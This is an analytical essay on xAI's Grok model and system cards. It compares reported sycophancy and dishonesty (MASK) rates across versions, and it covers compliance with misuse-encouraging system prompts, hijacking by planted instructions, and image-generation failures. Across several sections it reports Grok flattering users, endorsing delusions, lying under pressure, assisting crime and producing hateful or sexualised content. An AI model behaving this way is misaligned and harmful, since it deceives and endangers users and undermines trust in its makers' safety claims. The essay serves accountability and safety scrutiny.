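xAI released Grok 4.1 even though it was roughly three times as sycophantic as Grok 4 on the first test. In the text of its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote that training the model to be less sycophantic "reduces its sycophancy". That may be true compared with the same model before that training, but a reader who skips the table will think sycophancy had fallen since Grok 4.

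xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows a real improvement on the first test but almost none on the second. The second test is closer to what xAI blamed in July 2025, when it said that Grok had reinforced leanings users had already shown. By that measure, Grok still adjusted its answers to the user's beliefs in more than a third of cases. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, Grok 4.20 endorsed users' delusions in 2% of cases, compared with 4% for Grok 4 and 8% for Grok 4.1.

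SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published in August 2026 under the company's new name, reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04%, up from 0.01% for Grok 4.5. These figures come from the company's own test, so they do not continue the series in the table. The rates are also so low that the test is of little use for distinguishing between models.

The cards also report how often Grok goes along with harmful requests when its system prompt encourages misuse, which matters for a repeat of July. Grok 4 did so in 16% of scenarios, Grok 4.1 in 20% and Grok 4.20 in 32%. xAI explains that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more closely, including bad ones. That makes a chatbot more useful, but also more dangerous if someone accidentally gives it the wrong instructions. None of the three cards describes testing the model in hostile threads on X with the prompt it will use there, which would be the most obvious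 test.

xAI wrote that Grok 4's main protection against dishonesty and bias was instructions in the system prompt. An update that accidentally altered the prompt could therefore remove that protection.

xAI also admitted in the Grok 4 card, but not in its July thread, that previous generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and could be hijacked by instructions planted in the text they were reading. The account that in July gave directions for breaking into a user's home ran on Grok 3, one of those generations. In the same month as the card, xAI's head of legal affairs told the House members that the underlying model was not the source of the posts. A code update may have triggered them, as she said, but the admission makes it harder to believe that the model contributed nothing.

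xAI has also corrected one of its claims about testing, in the full sense of identifying the claim and saying what was wrong with it. In the Grok 4 card, it reported that it had translated thousands of harmful requests into several languages and that Grok had refused almost all of them. In the Grok 4.1 card, it explained that the results in previous cards covered only the English prompts, because of an error in the settings. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of requests that it should have refused. xAI did not rerun the older models, so nobody knows how Grok 4 would have done in Spanish or Arabic. Few users read model cards, but the correction is as clear as the ones missing from both companies' accounts of 2025.

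### A limit on dishonesty

The version of its risk framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August 2025 contains a promise with all three parts. The action is to hold back any model whose dishonesty rate is not below one in two on a public test called MASK, the trigger is the model's release, and the evidence is the score in the model card. In MASK, a model answers a question under pressure to lie and again without the pressure, and the dishonesty rate is how often the first answer contradicts the second.

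The limit is very lenient, since a model that lies in 49 cases out of 100 passes. Grok 4 scored 43%, and Grok 4.1 scored 49% in its reasoning mode. Within about a week of publishing the framework, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI did not directly acknowledge exceeding its limit. xAI may have thought honesty less important in a programming tool, but its framework made no exception for such tools. Outsiders could detect the breach only because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

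Elsewhere in the framework, xAI says only that it "may perform a post-mortem" after a serious incident and "may publish" its test results, so it could do neither without breaking a promise.

xAI also wrote in the framework that its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings, and it counted sycophancy among those propensities. Six weeks earlier, Musk had described Grok as too eager to please. As its example of a sycophantic chatbot, xAI cited OpenAI's first postmortem about GPT-4o.

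xAI's (2026) framework, in force since 30 June, is firmer in some respects. Evaluations are now "a precondition for release", and xAI will send incident reports to the authorities where the law requires it. Those authorities can ask questions the public can't. But postmortems, which xAI "may" write, are still optional. The chapters on loss of control and on accepting risks no longer give the one-in-two limit on dishonesty. That limit would be hard to apply now anyway, because the Grok 4.6 card reports dishonesty on a modified version of MASK.

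### The sexualised images

In 2026, six Democratic senators led by Jon Ossoff wrote to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the Pentagon's use of Grok. According to Jewish Insider, they cited Grok's recent record of "promoting Holocaust denial, spreading racist ideologies, and generating deepfake pornography of children", and said this content had led to several investigations. The passages that Jewish Insider quotes make these accusations without counts or examples, and do not describe what xAI had tested beforehand.

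xAI had already claimed safeguards in this area. In August 2025 it reported that filters on Grok 4 rejected requests for sexual material involving children. If the senators are right, either those filters failed or the picture tool did not have them.

xAI's tests do not help to decide between these explanations. The card for Grok 4.20 covers a model that produces only text and uses a separate tool, Grok Imagine, to make pictures on X and on its own website. The refusal tests in that card do not include the tool. In July 2025, too, xAI had said that the model was sound and that the failure came from the software around it.

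Nothing suggests that old instructions had returned to the prompt, as they had in July, when Grok produced the images, so xAI could say that it kept its promise to prevent that particular fault. But its August 2025 letter had also described "comprehensive pre-deployment safeguards" in general terms, and readers would have expected xAI to test whether Grok could undress a child in an image.

### Investigators from outside the company

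In all these cases, the company chose what to measure and what to publish. xAI let outside evaluators try an early version of Grok 4.20, but it did not name them or report what they found, and it released a later version.

After its incident, neither company promised to give an outside investigator access to its records. An investigator with that access could have determined when OpenAI's staff created their Slack channel about sycophancy and how often Grok wrote hateful replies in threads that contained no hate, two questions that the companies' 2025 accounts left open.

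Independent investigators would still depend on the company, which can decide whom to admit, how long they stay and which records they see, so they may miss relevant files. But they have their own reputations to protect, and they can publish findings the company would have left out.

A large customer may be able to demand similar access. After the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI in July 2025, a group of Jewish House Democrats asked Hegseth whether his department had audited Grok to make sure it could not produce anything like the antisemitic posts when the department used it. Ordinary X users have no contract to negotiate, so they depend on what xAI chooses to publish.
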